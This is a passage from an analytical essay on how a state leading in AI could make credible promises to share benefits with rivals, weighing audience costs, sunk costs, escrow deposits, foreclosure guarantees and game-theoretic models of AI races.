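A broken commitment therefore damages a state's credibility, and the damage is two to three times greater for a rival of the respondents' country than for an ally. When Takei measured the damage in other ways, such as support for the policy or trust in the government, only three of eight results were statistically significant. Learning of the broken commitment did not make respondents significantly less willing to work with either government. If a leading AI state broke its promise, other states might trust its promises less but keep doing business with it, which would be a mild penalty.

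### The historical criticism

Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs in real crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any. Leaders rarely make the clear commitments the theory depends on, because they want to keep their options open. When they do back down, they have plenty of excuses, such as that the opponent's action was not the kind they had warned about, or that a concession on another issue has made a response unnecessary. A government that wanted to stop sharing benefits could say that its rival had broken the deal first, or that payments were only being postponed.

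They also found that the public cares more about whether a policy is good than about whether it matches what the leader said earlier. In the cases they studied, dovish publics never punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. In the few crises where audience costs played some part, the public had wanted a hard line before the leader made any threat. It is hard to tell in those crises whether people were angry about the broken commitment or about a policy they disliked anyway.

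Defenders of the theory reply that evidence of audience costs is hard to find in history because, if the costs are high, leaders avoid making threats they may have to abandon, and opponents give way before a crisis begins. Takei and colleagues use this argument to justify experiments, since studies of actual crises will tend to underestimate the costs. Snyder and Borghard accept that leaders avoid reckless bluffs but think they do so mainly because bluffing is bad policy. A sharing promise would raise the same difficulty. If the leading state kept paying for twenty years, an observer could not easily tell whether it did so because of the penalty or because it found the arrangement useful.

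### Voters, allies and companies

Voters seem unlikely to punish a government for breaking a promise to a rival. If they care more about the policy than about whether the government keeps its word, they will punish it for ending the payments only if they wanted the payments to continue. Yoder argues that the public tends to value a reputation for resolve and is more willing to punish concessions than displays of strength. Patell and Guest also doubt that Americans would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country seemed to benefit. In the experiment that Takei and Paolino repeated, respondents did not mind a broken promise even though it took the country into a conflict. Voters would probably have even less reason to object to ending the payments, since that would save the country money.

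Allies have a better reason to object. If the leader breaks its word to a rival, its allies may doubt its promises to them, and Yoder notes that they could leave or seek their own nuclear weapons. But this deters the leader only if it needs these allies, they can manage without it, and they disapprove of the breach. Takei's results give some reason to doubt the last condition, because Americans were much more forgiving of Japan than of China. America's allies might be just as forgiving of the United States if it broke a promise to Beijing.

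Libya offers similar evidence. Cebul and colleagues recount that Muammar al-Gadhafi gave up his nuclear programme after the United States repeatedly assured him that it would not seek to overthrow him, and that the United States arguably broke those assurances when it intervened in 2011. Britain and France fought alongside the United States rather than punishing it.

The leader can give its allies a stronger motive to hold it to its promise by including them in the deal. If one fund paid both the rival and a dozen friendly states, the allies would lose money as well as confidence in the leader if it stopped the payments. The leader could still try to cut off the rival alone, so the treaty would have to make all payments rise and fall together. Even then, the allies' threat to leave would lose force once the leader became dominant and they depended on it.

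Fearon doubted that tying hands would work well over long periods. Audience costs fall on the leader who made the commitment, and a successor can blame that leader for a bad deal. In the passage Yoder quotes, Fearon concludes that sunk costs may be "the only feasible options" for long-term signals.

Domestic groups that profit from sharing might partly answer this objection, because they would remain after a change of government. Suppose the government paid its own AI companies to run services for foreign hospitals and schools. The companies would lose contracts if sharing stopped, so they would lobby against stopping it, whoever was in office and whatever voters thought of the rival. A cash transfer creates no such lobby, so a leader that wants its promise to last may do better to share services, even though it can switch them off more easily. None of the experiments described here tested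 this kind of pressure, and its power to deter is limited. If the contracts were worth 5 to the companies, a government that stood to gain 40 by reneging could compensate them in full and still be 35 ahead.

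## The case for sinking costs: paying before the lead is secure

The main attraction of sinking costs is that a later government cannot undo a payment that foreign hospitals have already spent, whereas it can compensate a lobby, repeal a law or wait for voters to lose interest. The rival does not need to know who would punish the leader for breaking its promise in twenty years, because the leader has already paid.

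Fearon thought that sunk costs might be the only way to signal over long periods, partly because leaders change. In the passage Yoder quotes, Fearon also mentions the difficulty of tying hands "against unknown adversaries". A promise to share the gains from AI would have to hold in dealings with rivals whose aims may have changed since it was made. Yoder adds that later empirical studies support Fearon's reasoning. But that reasoning is about which signals a state can send over long periods, and those signals may still fail to persuade anyone.

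### Paying while money is scarce

The case is stronger for AI than for most long-term promises, because AI may change what money is worth to the leader. Patell and Guest point out that powerful AI could bring enough economic growth to make today's very large sums seem trivial later. Growth on that scale would weaken any penalty fixed in money. Suppose the leader agrees to forfeit 1 per cent of its present national income if it reneges. If its economy then grows tenfold, the penalty will be only 0.1 per cent of its income. If it pays the same sum today, it gives up the full 1 per cent, while it still has to cut something else to find the money.

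Sechser's *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy* reviews a related argument from *Cheap Threats* (2016), by Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain. She argues that the cost of a threat is useful because it filters out states that are not serious. After the Cold War, drones, contractors and an all-volunteer army made force less costly for the United States, so in her view its threats were weaker evidence of its resolve. By her count, 55 per cent of American threats succeeded during the Cold War and 25 per cent afterwards.

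Sechser is not convinced, because the count covers only 19 threats and he doubts three of the Cold War successes. Without those three, the earlier success rate falls to 27 per cent. He also asks why an adversary would doubt a threat that costs so little to carry out.

If AI makes the leader so rich that sharing is cheap, a payment reveals less about the leader's intentions, but the leader also has less reason to stop paying. This should reassure a rival that worries only about the money. It should be less reassuring to a rival that fears domination, because the leader would have much more to gain from dominating it than from ending the payments.

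### Burning and transferring

A leader could sink fifty billion dollars by destroying that much gold or by giving the money to a fund that other states control. Both costs are sunk, but only the transfer leaves the rival with something whatever the leader does next.

Yoder notes that nearly all the sunk costs states use to support threats are also investments that improve their odds in a war or make the war cheaper. *Signaling or Safeguarding*, a dissertation on crisis bargaining, uses a formal model that includes the military value of mobilization. In this model, sinking costs can be a better choice than tying hands because mobilizing leaves the state readier to fight if deterrence fails. A transfer to a rival is also a hedge, but for the recipient, which keeps the money if the leader's promise turns out to be false.

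The transfer can also be part of what the leader promised. In the earlier example, sharing 2 a year indefinitely costs the leader 20 in today's terms. If it puts 20 into the fund now, it keeps the whole promise on the first day, and later governments have no payments left to stop. An honest leader loses nothing by paying early, since it meant to pay that amount anyway, while a deceptive leader loses all 20. Unlike a sunk cost in Fearon's sense, the advance also reduces what the leader can later gain by reneging. If half of the 40 that a deceptive leader gains in the running example were money saved, the advance would remove that 20 and leave the 20 that comes from dominance.

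However, the leader cannot hand over gains it does not yet have. Suppose it promises other states a tenth of its national income every year and pays them 5 per cent of its present income in advance. If its economy grows tenfold, the advance will cover about eighteen days of the payments it will owe by then.

Borrowing could let the leader pay more up front. In Fearon's example of a shift in power, the rival could get 4 by fighting now, and the leader could credibly offer only this year's output, worth 1. If the leader borrowed slightly more than 3 against its future output and handed that over too, the rival would do better by accepting. The leader would keep almost 6 of the total 10, whereas a war would give it at most 5. Its lenders would then bear the risk of default, but they may be able to go to court, which a foreign government cannot do.

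The bargain also fails if the rival can take the money and attack anyway. Patell and Guest's game does not raise this problem, because the leader burns the sunk cost, which reduces its own payoffs and adds nothing to the rival's. If the leader instead transferred money that the rival kept in every case, all of the rival's payoffs would rise by the same amount. With a one-in-five chance of a broken promise, waiting would still leave the rival 10 worse off than acting, so it would still act.

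The payment gives the rival a reason to wait only if the rival would lose the money by attacking, for example because a neutral bank would freeze the fund. A rival that saw a 15 per cent chance of a broken promise would then need a payment of 5 to make waiting as good as acting. An honest leader would pay up to 10 to avoid preventive action. A payment of 10 raises the highest risk of a broken promise that the rival will accept from one in ten to one in five, which is just enough for the rival in the running example. The payment compensates the rival for the risk but doesn't help it judge whether the leader is honest, because a deceptive leader would pay as well.

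### Why a deceptive leader would pay too

A payment can help the rival judge whether a leader is honest only if honest leaders are willing to pay more than deceptive ones. Patell and Guest show that in their game, deceptive leaders are willing to pay more.

In the running example, the rival's trust is worth 10 to an honest leader and 50 to a deceptive one, so each will pay at most that amount for it.

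| Size of the payment | Honest leader | Deceptive leader |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | Pays | Pays |
| Between 10 and 50 | Refuses | Pays if the rival will believe it |
| Above 50 | Refuses | Refuses |

A deceptive leader can therefore copy every payment that an honest leader can afford. A payment of 30 should make the rival more suspicious, because only a deceptive leader could profit from it.

In Patell and Guest's notation, the two limits are c, the cost of preventive action to the leader, and V_D + c, where V_D is a deceptive leader's gain from exploiting its advantage. Their proof resembles the argument about penalties. If only honest leaders paid, a deceptive leader would gain by copying them unless the payment exceeded V_D + c, and an honest leader would rather face preventive action than pay that much.

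The result also holds if the rival would trust a paying leader only half the time. An honest leader would then pay up to 5 and a deceptive one up to 25. In Slantchev's game with threats, by contrast, a sunk cost too small to stop bluffing could still make war less likely.

Tying hands could separate honest leaders from deceptive ones if a deceptive leader feared leaving its advantage unused. Patell and Guest find that this fear makes no difference when leaders sink costs instead, because a deceptive leader can still exploit its advantage after it has paid.

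Paying early may also indirectly tie the leader's hands a little, because voters may object more to a government that breaks a promise after spending heavily on it than to one that only breaks a promise. But the effect could be the opposite if voters resented the expense from the start and were glad to see the policy end.

Some scholars are much more optimistic about reassurance. Yoder quotes Andrew Kydd's view that signals that separate the types "will always be available", so if reassurance fails, the natural conclusion is that at least one side was hostile. This belief could be dangerous, because a rival that held it might ask the leader for a payment of 50 and treat a refusal as proof of bad faith, even though an honest leader in Patell and Guest's game would refuse.

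### When honesty is worth more than betrayal

The copying objection depends on how much an honest leader gains from peace. Patell and Guest set this gain at zero, so an honest leader pays only to avoid preventive action. The following extension, which is not in their paper, relaxes that assumption.

Suppose that an honest leader values a lasting partnership with the rival at 60, because of trade, joint research or a safer world. It will now pay up to 70 to be believed, which is the 60 it hopes to gain plus the 10 it avoids losing. A deceptive leader still gains 40 from betrayal and will pay no more than 50. Only an honest leader would therefore pay between 50 and 70, so the rival can safely wait when it sees such a payment.

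If W is the value of the partnership to an honest leader, the limits are W + c for the honest leader and V_D + c for the deceptive one, where c is the cost of preventive action. Separation is possible only when W is greater than V_D, so the partnership must be worth more to the honest leader than betrayal is to the deceptive one. Because c raises both limits equally, a rival cannot make the signal more informative by threatening a harsher response, unless that response would hurt honest leaders more than deceptive ones.

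Separation is expensive even when it is possible. An honest leader that pays 51 keeps only 9 of the 60 that the partnership is worth to it. The payment is also about five times what preventive action would have cost, so a government that saw it only as a way to avoid an attack would not make it.

Transferring money to the rival can make it easier to tell an honest leader from a deceptive one than burning the money would. Suppose the partnership is worth only 20 to an honest leader, but the leader also counts half of whatever the rival receives as a gain, because it wanted to share anyway. It would burn at most 30, which a deceptive leader could copy. But a transfer of 60 would cost it only 30 on net, so it would transfer up to 60, while a deceptive leader that cared nothing for the rival would transfer at most 50. This favours benefit sharing over other sunk costs, provided the rival has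 good reason to think honest leaders value its welfare this much.

Whether W is likely to exceed V_D depends on what the leader would gain from betrayal. If it would only save 20 by ending its payments, a partnership worth slightly more than 20 would be enough. If it could dominate every other state, Patell and Guest think the gains could be enormous, and it is hard to see what partnership would be worth as much. They do mention that betrayal might force the United States to rule as a tyrant when it could have prospered without doing so. But a leader that minds this is already partly honest, and the rival is worried about a leader that doesn't mind.

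The rival also has to know roughly how much a deceptive leader would gain. Suppose, as in the earlier example of penalties, that half of deceptive leaders would gain 60 and the other half 20. If the partnership is worth 60 to an honest leader, a payment of 40 keeps out only the second group. Of every hundred leaders, 80 honest and 10 deceptive ones would pay, so about 11 per cent of those that paid would break their promise, just above the rival's limit of 10 per cent. A penalty of 20 brought the risk down to exactly 10 per cent because the leaders it deterred kept their promises, whereas the payment drives them into conflict with the rival.

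A payment that distinguishes a government that intends to share from one that doesn't is evidence only about the government that made it. The rival may still doubt later governments, and those doubts alone can be enough to make it act. This is a serious problem for Fearon's argument about long-term strategy. Nobody can reverse the payment, but what the rival learned from it can go out of date at the next election. A series of payments approved by governments of different parties would be better evidence, because it would depend less on the aims of one president.

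### Nuclear guarantees and nuclear weapons abroad

*Signaling Alliance Commitments* (Fuhrmann and Sechser, 2014) compared the two kinds of signal using the history of nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power can tie its hands by publicly promising to defend a friendly state. It can also sink costs by stationing nuclear weapons on that state's territory. Many scholars and officials believed the weapons showed a stronger commitment and so were more likely to discourage an attack.

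Fuhrmann and Sechser used declassified documents and other historical sources to identify 23 foreign nuclear deployments between 1945 and 2000, then examined whether the host countries were less likely to be attacked than other countries. *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs* (Fuhrmann and Sechser, 2014), a summary of the results, reports that hosting the weapons had no effect on the risk of attack. Many hosts were never attacked, but neither were many countries without the weapons, and the difference between the groups was statistically negligible. Having a nuclear-armed ally, however, was one of the best ways to deter an attack, and such alliances deterred far better than ordinary ones. Fuhrmann and Sechser conclude that "Words, in this case, are as good as deeds."

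The result counts against the idea that a state must pay in advance to be believed. But it is an imperfect test of sunk costs, for several reasons:

- Nuclear deployments are not purely sunk costs. In an example that Patell and Guest take from Quek, building a nuclear base abroad is a sunk cost, but maintaining it is an installment cost. The sender can also take the weapons home, whereas it cannot recover money that a recipient has spent.
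- Hosts such as West Germany, Italy and Turkey were already American allies. For them, the comparison measures what the weapons added to a guarantee, and a payment might matter more where no guarantee existed.
- Nuclear powers may have sent weapons to the countries in most danger. If so, hosts could have suffered as many attacks as other countries even though the weapons protected them, unless the statistical analysis fully allowed for the difference in danger.
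- The weapons may have been meant mainly for another audience. In a dissertation on American deployments, Sorg finds that the pattern fits the aim of assuring allies better than the aim of deterring their enemies. Fuhrmann and Sechser measured attacks, so their result does not show whether the allies felt reassured.

A larger difference is that these signals supported a threat to fight. An attacker had to believe that the nuclear power would defend its ally, and the nuclear power usually had its own reasons to do so, including its reputation with other allies. A promise to share benefits has to hold even after the leader may no longer need partners. The success of nuclear guarantees is therefore only weak evidence that public commitments would bind an AI leader, and the weapons' failure to add protection is only weak evidence that transferring money would not reassure a rival.

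Better evidence may be hard to find. Quek describes the research on whether costly signals work as mixed, and observes that policymakers rarely cite the logic of sinking costs when they send such signals. Yoder reports that Dan Altman and Quek found few pure sunk costs in international politics. States much more often choose costs they can partly recover by doing what they said they would.

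## The case for costs the leader recovers by keeping its word

A state may recover some costs that it pays at the start by doing what it promised. Such a cost fits neither of Fearon's categories, because paying at the start rules out tying hands and the possibility of recovery means the cost is not sunk. It is one of two mechanisms Quek adds to Fearon's pair. The table gives an example of each of the four for a promise to share benefits.

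| | The leader bears the cost whatever it does later | The cost depends on whether the leader keeps its word |
|---|---|---|
| **The leader pays now** | Sinking costs: it gives fifty billion dollars to a fund that other states control | Reducible costs: it deposits fifty billion dollars with a neutral bank, which returns the money if the leader shares as promised |
| **The leader pays later** | Installment costs: it signs a contract that it cannot cancel to power and staff data centres abroad for thirty years | Tying hands: it pledges a tenth of its AI tax revenue in public, and voters and other governments punish it if it stops paying |

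Quek's examples of reducible costs come from threats of war. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantánamo. The evacuation had an immediate cost but would have reduced American losses in a war, so it made the threat of war more believable without improving the odds of winning. Soviet intelligence also reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. Khrushchev received that report just before deciding to write a letter proposing a settlement.

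For this kind of cost to support a sharing promise, the leader must recover it by sharing and lose it by stopping. Few ordinary investments meet this condition, because most are useful either way. CSET gives the example of investing in more interpretable AI models, whose workings people can inspect, but a developer would probably benefit from such models whether or not it kept any promise. A deposit can meet the condition, because a contract can specify exactly what the leader must do to get its money back.

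### Why installment costs do not help

Installment costs can be large. Quek estimates that maintaining one NATO nuclear base costs about 260 million dollars a year, while all the specialised structures for storing the weapons at European airbases cost 384 million dollars to build. But in Patell and Guest's game, installment costs fail, as sunk costs do, because a deceptive leader can copy any schedule of payments that an honest one can afford.

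Paying later makes the signal safer to send, because the leader never pays if the rival attacks first. If the rival believed the signal only half the time, an honest leader would still accept installments worth 10, but would sink only 5 upfront. A deceptive leader's limit would also be twice as high with installments, at 50 instead of 25, so the rival would learn no more from them than from an upfront cost.

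These figures assume that the leader cannot stop paying. Quek describes cases where this holds, such as a structure that would cost more to dismantle than to maintain. If the sender can stop, he notes, the installments create their own commitment problem, and the sender may have to tie its hands to make them believable. A leader that intends to stop can promise installments of any size, including ones an honest leader could not afford.

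A leader that promises to share benefits would deliver them in installments, which it could stop. The promise therefore needs something else to make it credible, and a deposit is one option.

### How a deposit binds the leader

Suppose the leader places money in escrow with a neutral bank, which returns it only if the leader keeps its promise. Patell and Guest count reducible costs like this among the more promising signals because the leader stands to lose something material. If the leader breaks its promise, the bank keeps the money, so the penalty doesn't depend on voters caring about a promise to an adversary or on other states risking their relations with a dominant power to punish it. The main drawback they see, apart from the size of the deposit, is that governments have almost no experience using escrow this way.

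The deposit must be at least as large as the gain from reneging, which is also the condition for tied hands. A deceptive leader that reneges gains 40 but loses the deposit, so the rival can safely wait if the deposit is at least 40. An honest leader that would sink no more than 10 can still post a deposit of 40 because it expects to get the money back. Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, derives essentially the same condition in a general model of trust. His "hostage" is anything valuable that a person pledges and will lose by abusing someone's trust. One of his examples is an employee who buys a house near a new job, which makes it expensive to leave early.

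A deposit may have a psychological advantage over a penalty of the same size. Quek cites research suggesting that people take greater risks to recover a loss than to make an equal gain, so a government may try especially hard to get its money back. In his survey experiments, reducible costs were the only kind that made a threat more credible even when they were small.

A deposit increases the leader's loss if the rival attacks anyway. A leader that has tied its hands then loses 10, but in Patell and Guest's game a leader that has deposited 40 loses 50. If the leader expects preventive action unless it sends a signal, tying its hands is worthwhile however small the chance of success. The deposit is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk of an attack to one in five or less, because a one-in-five chance of losing 50 is as bad as a certain loss of 10. For a deposit of 90, the limit is one in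 ten. The contract could return the money if the rival attacked first, but then the bank would have to decide who had broken the agreement.

A deposit of 40 also reduces what the rival's trust is worth to a deceptive leader from 50 to 10, because a breach is no longer profitable. The trust is also worth 10 to an honest leader, so a modest difference in how burdensome they find the deposit could separate the two. In Raub's extended model, a pledge distinguishes reliable people from unreliable ones only if the reliable find it less burdensome to make. A leader that hoped to dominate others might find tying up its assets more inconvenient than an honest one would. If the inconvenience amounted to a loss of more than 10 for a deceptive leader and less than 10 for an honest one, only the honest leader would make the deposit.

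### When to return the deposit

If the bank returns the deposit on a fixed date, or when AI reaches an agreed milestone, a deceptive leader can wait until then and renege the next day. If the bank instead keeps the money forever and pays the leader no return on it, the money is as good as spent, and the leader has nothing more to lose by reneging.

Patell and Guest suggest depositing something that the leader can keep using, such as AI chips in a country where it has little control. The leader could run the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the leader broke its promise. A bank deposit could work similarly if the bank paid interest for as long as the leader kept its word.

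They also consider returning the deposit long after the leader reaches an agreed level of AI, which would give the rival a period of relative safety in which to negotiate or catch up. A temporary arrangement may be more useful for sharing than for restraint, because the rival can keep much of what it has received when the arrangement ends.

Climate economists have designed a deposit for promises that require action every year. In *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club*, Gersbach, Hummel and Winkler (2021) propose that countries pay into a common fund at the start. Each year the fund pays countries back part of its assets according to how far each has cut its emissions, with weights that differ by country. Governments choose their own policies but get less back if they cut less. An earlier design by Gerber and Wichardt returned deposits only to countries that met an exact target.

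A proportional refund would suit a sharing promise because it also penalizes a leader that delivers late or in part. Suppose sharing costs the leader 2 a year, and the bank refunds 2 after a year of full delivery and 1 after a year of half delivery. The leader then saves nothing by delivering less. A deposit of 20 can fund these refunds indefinitely if it earns a return equal to the discount rate in the earlier examples. The leader would save exactly 20 by ending its payments for good, so the deposit still meets the condition on size, and the leader can no longer wait for a set refund date and then stop paying.

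If the leader promises cash, such a deposit has little advantage over paying the rival 20 at the start, since either costs the leader 20 in today's terms. The deposit is more useful when the leader cannot yet deliver what it promised, such as access to models it has not built.

### How large it can be

Patell and Guest doubt that a politically acceptable deposit would be large enough to deter an aggressive leader, especially if AI makes the gain from reneging grow. One remedy they mention is to increase the deposit as the leader's economy grows, but each increase would be another promise the leader could break. Gersbach and colleagues calculate that a modest climate agreement among all countries would need an initial fund of less than 0.5 per cent of world GDP, but a leader that could dominate every other state would probably gain far more from reneging than a country would from missing its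 climate target.

The rival may also misjudge how much the deposit matters to the leader. Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* gives an example from the twelfth-century English civil war. John Marshal was holding Newbury Castle against King Stephen. He asked for three days, promised to surrender if no help came, and gave the king his young son William as a hostage. He then used the time to bring in troops and supplies. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he had another son and could make more. Stephen had overestimated how much the hostage mattered to John, and Stephen could not bring himself to kill the boy. A refund that the leader has to earn each year avoids the difficulty of carrying out a threat, since the bank can enforce the agreement by doing nothing.

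The risk of mistakes limits how large the deposit can be. The bank might keep the money after a technical failure or a disputed delivery, and Raub shows that a pledge can be too valuable to make if its owner could lose it without having cheated. With a 5 per cent risk of a mistake, the deposit in the running example would have to be between about 42 and 200. The lower limit is above 40 because a leader that keeps its word may lose the money anyway. The upper limit is 200 because the expected loss from mistakes then equals the 10 that preventive action would cost. If the risk is 20 per cent, both limits are 50, and if it is any higher, no deposit works.

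### Who could take the money

A dominant leader might recover its deposit by force. Patell and Guest suggest that the holder could destroy the assets as soon as it noticed an attack on the rival, so the leader would have to strike the holder and the rival at once. A leader that only stopped sharing would not otherwise have to attack anyone, but to get its deposit back it would have to openly attack a neutral country. That might deter a government that wanted to save money, but it would be a weak obstacle for one ready to dominate everyone.

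Whoever holds the deposit may also be tempted to keep it. Friedman points out that a cash deposit gives the party holding it a reason to break the agreement, and that a hostage such as a son avoids this because he is valuable only to his family. A neutral bank has less reason to cheat than the rival would, but the contract still has to say who gets the money after a breach. Raub reports experiments in which people were much more willing to trust when the pledge would compensate them. If the rival received the forfeited 40, it would lose 60 instead of 100 from a broken promise, and could accept a one-in-six chance of that happening. But it would also have a reason to allege a breach. If it received the deposit even after attacking the leader, the 40 it collected would more than cover the 10 it lost from the conflict, and a deposit meant to prevent a war would give it a reason to start one.

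### Removing the option to renege

A leader will forfeit a deposit if it gains enough by breaking its promise. Patell and Guest also discuss foreclosure guarantees, which are actions that make it very difficult or impossible for the leader to break its promise later. To back a promise of restraint, the leader might build only AI systems that lack the abilities it would need to dominate other states, or that refuse to use those abilities whoever gives the order. The leader would then have no way to dominate other states, however much it stood to gain.

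They see serious technical obstacles. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and the rival would have to be sure the leader had no secret systems. Even a system that could not threaten anyone directly might help invent weapons or build a successor without the same limits.

A guarantee could also be temporary. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes AI hardware that users could bind to a set of rules for a fixed period, with no way to revoke the rules early. The devices could prove to other parties that the commitment existed. If users also agreed to renew the commitment some time before it expired, a failure to renew would warn the other parties that a breach might be coming.

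Such guarantees fit restraint better than sharing. A leader can keep a promise not to attack by giving up the ability to attack, but delivering benefits requires it to act. Locked hardware might prevent the leader from excluding foreign users, but it could not make the leader supply electricity, replace broken chips or train the next model. The leader can share some things irreversibly, for example by publishing a model, but it still has to choose whether to publish the next one.

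A foreclosure guarantee could still make a sharing promise easier to enforce. If half of the deceptive leader's gain of 40 again comes from dominance, a leader that gave up the means to dominate others could gain only 20, by withholding payments. A deposit of 20 would then be enough to secure those payments.

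## The view that promises hold only while the rival can retaliate

Penalties, payments and deposits all require the rival to rely on something other than its own strength, such as foreign voters or a neutral bank. Sceptics think a prudent government would not do so. They believe a great power keeps a promise to another only while the other can hurt it.

### Why a prudent rival looks at capabilities

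Sceptics start from the premise that a rival can know little about the leader's intentions. Yoder argues that good behaviour proves little while others can still constrain the leader. Intentions also change, and dominance itself may change them. Patell and Guest, who do not share the sceptics' conclusion, point out that a rival may expect the United States to become more aggressive as it nears dominance. No official has ever held that much power, so a rival cannot judge from anyone's record how they would use it.

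Trusting the leader could also be a permanent mistake. In the running example, the rival loses 100 from a broken promise and tolerates a one-in-ten risk. If it expected to be at the leader's mercy permanently, it might put the loss at 1,000 and tolerate only a one-in-a-hundred risk. Hardly any signal could make it 99 per cent sure that a foreign government and all its successors would keep the promise. But the rival does not need to know whether the leader wants to dominate it if the leader has no means of doing so.

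Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, apply this reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities" and that each will threaten to disable any project that looks like a bid for dominance. They also predict that states would break a treaty to halt AI development without the threat of force. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance that the United States would use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. They still want agreements, but they think wary states will accept limits only if they can detect and stop violations.

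Both works assert that states cannot trust such assurances but offer little argument for this. Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja never consider whether a state could build trust deliberately.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from similar premises but are more hopeful. They assume that states put survival first and that being at an adversary's mercy is among the worst outcomes. They argue that racing to superintelligence is so dangerous that each state would rather hold back if the other did too. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too.

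Katzke and Futerman want both states to forgo superintelligence, so neither would have to trust a dominant leader. They regard public statements as a relatively weak way to commit and rely mainly on verification. They also warn that whoever controlled a superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country. If so, voters and courts, like the rival, might lose the power to punish a broken promise.

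*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, is a RAND collection on what would follow if AI matched or surpassed people across most kinds of work. It has little on promises, but in the most relevant chapter Karl Mueller writes that a state can reassure its rivals by remaining vulnerable to punishment, provided they believe they will be able to inflict enough of it. He doubts that the United States could easily make its AI industry vulnerable in this way, because the industry is large, redundant and mostly privately owned.

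Mueller adds that rewards have credibility problems too. They tend to work best when they are ongoing and depend on good behaviour, and when the agreement leaves little to gain from reneging.

### A pact that both sides enforce by threatening to race

Stafford and Trager model a pact of roughly this kind in *The IAEA Solution* (2022). The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons. In the model, the leader shares some of its AI discoveries, and the rival stops pursuing "transformative AI", a breakthrough that decides the contest. Each period runs as follows.

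1. Each state decides whether to do research. Research has a cost and may yield a discovery, but it may also cause an accident that harms both states.
2. Any discovery may turn out to be the breakthrough, and nobody knows in advance which one will. The state that makes it gains in every later period, the other state loses, and neither has any further moves.
3. If the breakthrough has not come, the state that knows more decides how much to share. It keeps the whole benefit of a discovery that only it has, while the two states split the benefit of one that both have.

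Under the pact, the rival does no research. Whenever the leader discovers something new, it gives the rival one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader withholds a discovery or the rival starts research, the pact ends for good and each state does whatever research suits it.

The pact can be attractive to both states. On average, the rival's knowledge grows as fast as it would have through its own research, and the rival saves the expense. The leader is sure to reach the breakthrough first, and there are fewer accidents because only one state is experimenting.

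Whether the two states keep the pact can depend on how far ahead the leader is. As its lead grows, the leader has less to fear from a race and so less reason to share, while the rival has less hope of winning and so more reason to accept. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, the winner gains 1 from the breakthrough in each later period and the loser loses 4.

| Rival is behind by | Leader | Rival | Outcome |
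|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | Would share | Would rather race | Race |
| 2 discoveries | Would share | Would hold back | Pact |
| 3 or more | Would rather withhold | Would hold back | Race |

Higher stakes can make the pact easier to sustain. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing the race from 4 to 1, the rival will hold back whatever the gap, but the leader no longer fears a race enough to share at all. When the leader has more to lose, it will share with a rival that is further behind.

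The middle range does not appear in every version of the model. If ordinary AI advances bring little benefit, a rival that is far enough behind gives up without being offered anything. If accidents are harmful enough, the leader may go on sharing however far behind the rival is, just to keep it from experimenting. If ordinary advances are too valuable, the two sides reach no pact, whatever the gap. The model counts discoveries in abstract units, and Stafford and Trager leave open how governments would measure them, so a government cannot use it to judge whether a six-month lead is too small or too large.

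### Why cash can fail where knowledge works

Stafford and Trager also let the leader pay the rival to stay out of the race. In some cases, cash works where sharing knowledge does not. In others, payment fails because the leader keeps extending its lead while paying.

Suppose the leader would stop sharing benefits once it was five discoveries ahead, because the rival could no longer race effectively. The rival can foresee this, so it would do better to start racing when it is four behind. The leader expects that and stops sharing when it is three ahead. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step, back to the first time the leader would share, so the two never make the deal.

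The deal breaks down in this way when discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is still far off. If discoveries are slow, the payments may last long enough to be worth having. Sharing knowledge avoids the problem because it keeps the gap constant, so the rival can always go back to racing.

This complicates benefit sharing. Stafford and Trager mention, but do not model, the option of instead letting the rival use the leader's AI through an API. That would also let the gap grow, so it should be vulnerable to the same unravelling. Sharing cash and services preserves the leader's lead, so it does little to preserve the rival's power to enforce the promise. Sharing knowledge does preserve that power, but it comes close to power sharing.

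The pact also ends when the leader reaches the breakthrough. The leader does not share that discovery, and the rival is worse off for having lost in every later period. A rival that accepts the pact accepts eventual defeat in return for benefits along the way. The model therefore offers the sceptics a way to make promises hold before the leader is dominant, but no reason to expect them to hold afterwards.

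### A rival with doubts needs less reassurance

The sceptics' case is strongest when the rival is sure the leader will become dominant. Patell and Guest reply that a real government would have several doubts. It might doubt that AI can give any state that kind of dominance, that the United States is on course to achieve it, or that the United States would abuse it.

The rival can combine these doubts by multiplying the probabilities. Suppose it sees a 50 per cent chance that dominance is possible, a 60 per cent chance that this leader would then achieve it, and a 40 per cent chance that the leader would then break its promise. The overall risk is 12 per cent, just above the 10 per cent limit in the running example. A signal that lowered the chance of a broken promise from 40 to 30 per cent would bring the overall risk down to 9 per cent, and the rival would wait. If the rival were certain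 that the leader would achieve dominance, the signal would have to lower the chance of a broken promise to 10 per cent.

The rival might also expect to catch up in AI or gain some other strategic advantage, which would make the leader's dominance temporary. If that halved the rival's expected loss to 50, it would tolerate a risk of one in five and could wait without any signal. The leader's commitments would also need to last only until the balance changed. Mueller notes that Chinese leaders might not want to stop an American breakthrough at all if they expected to copy it and use it better.

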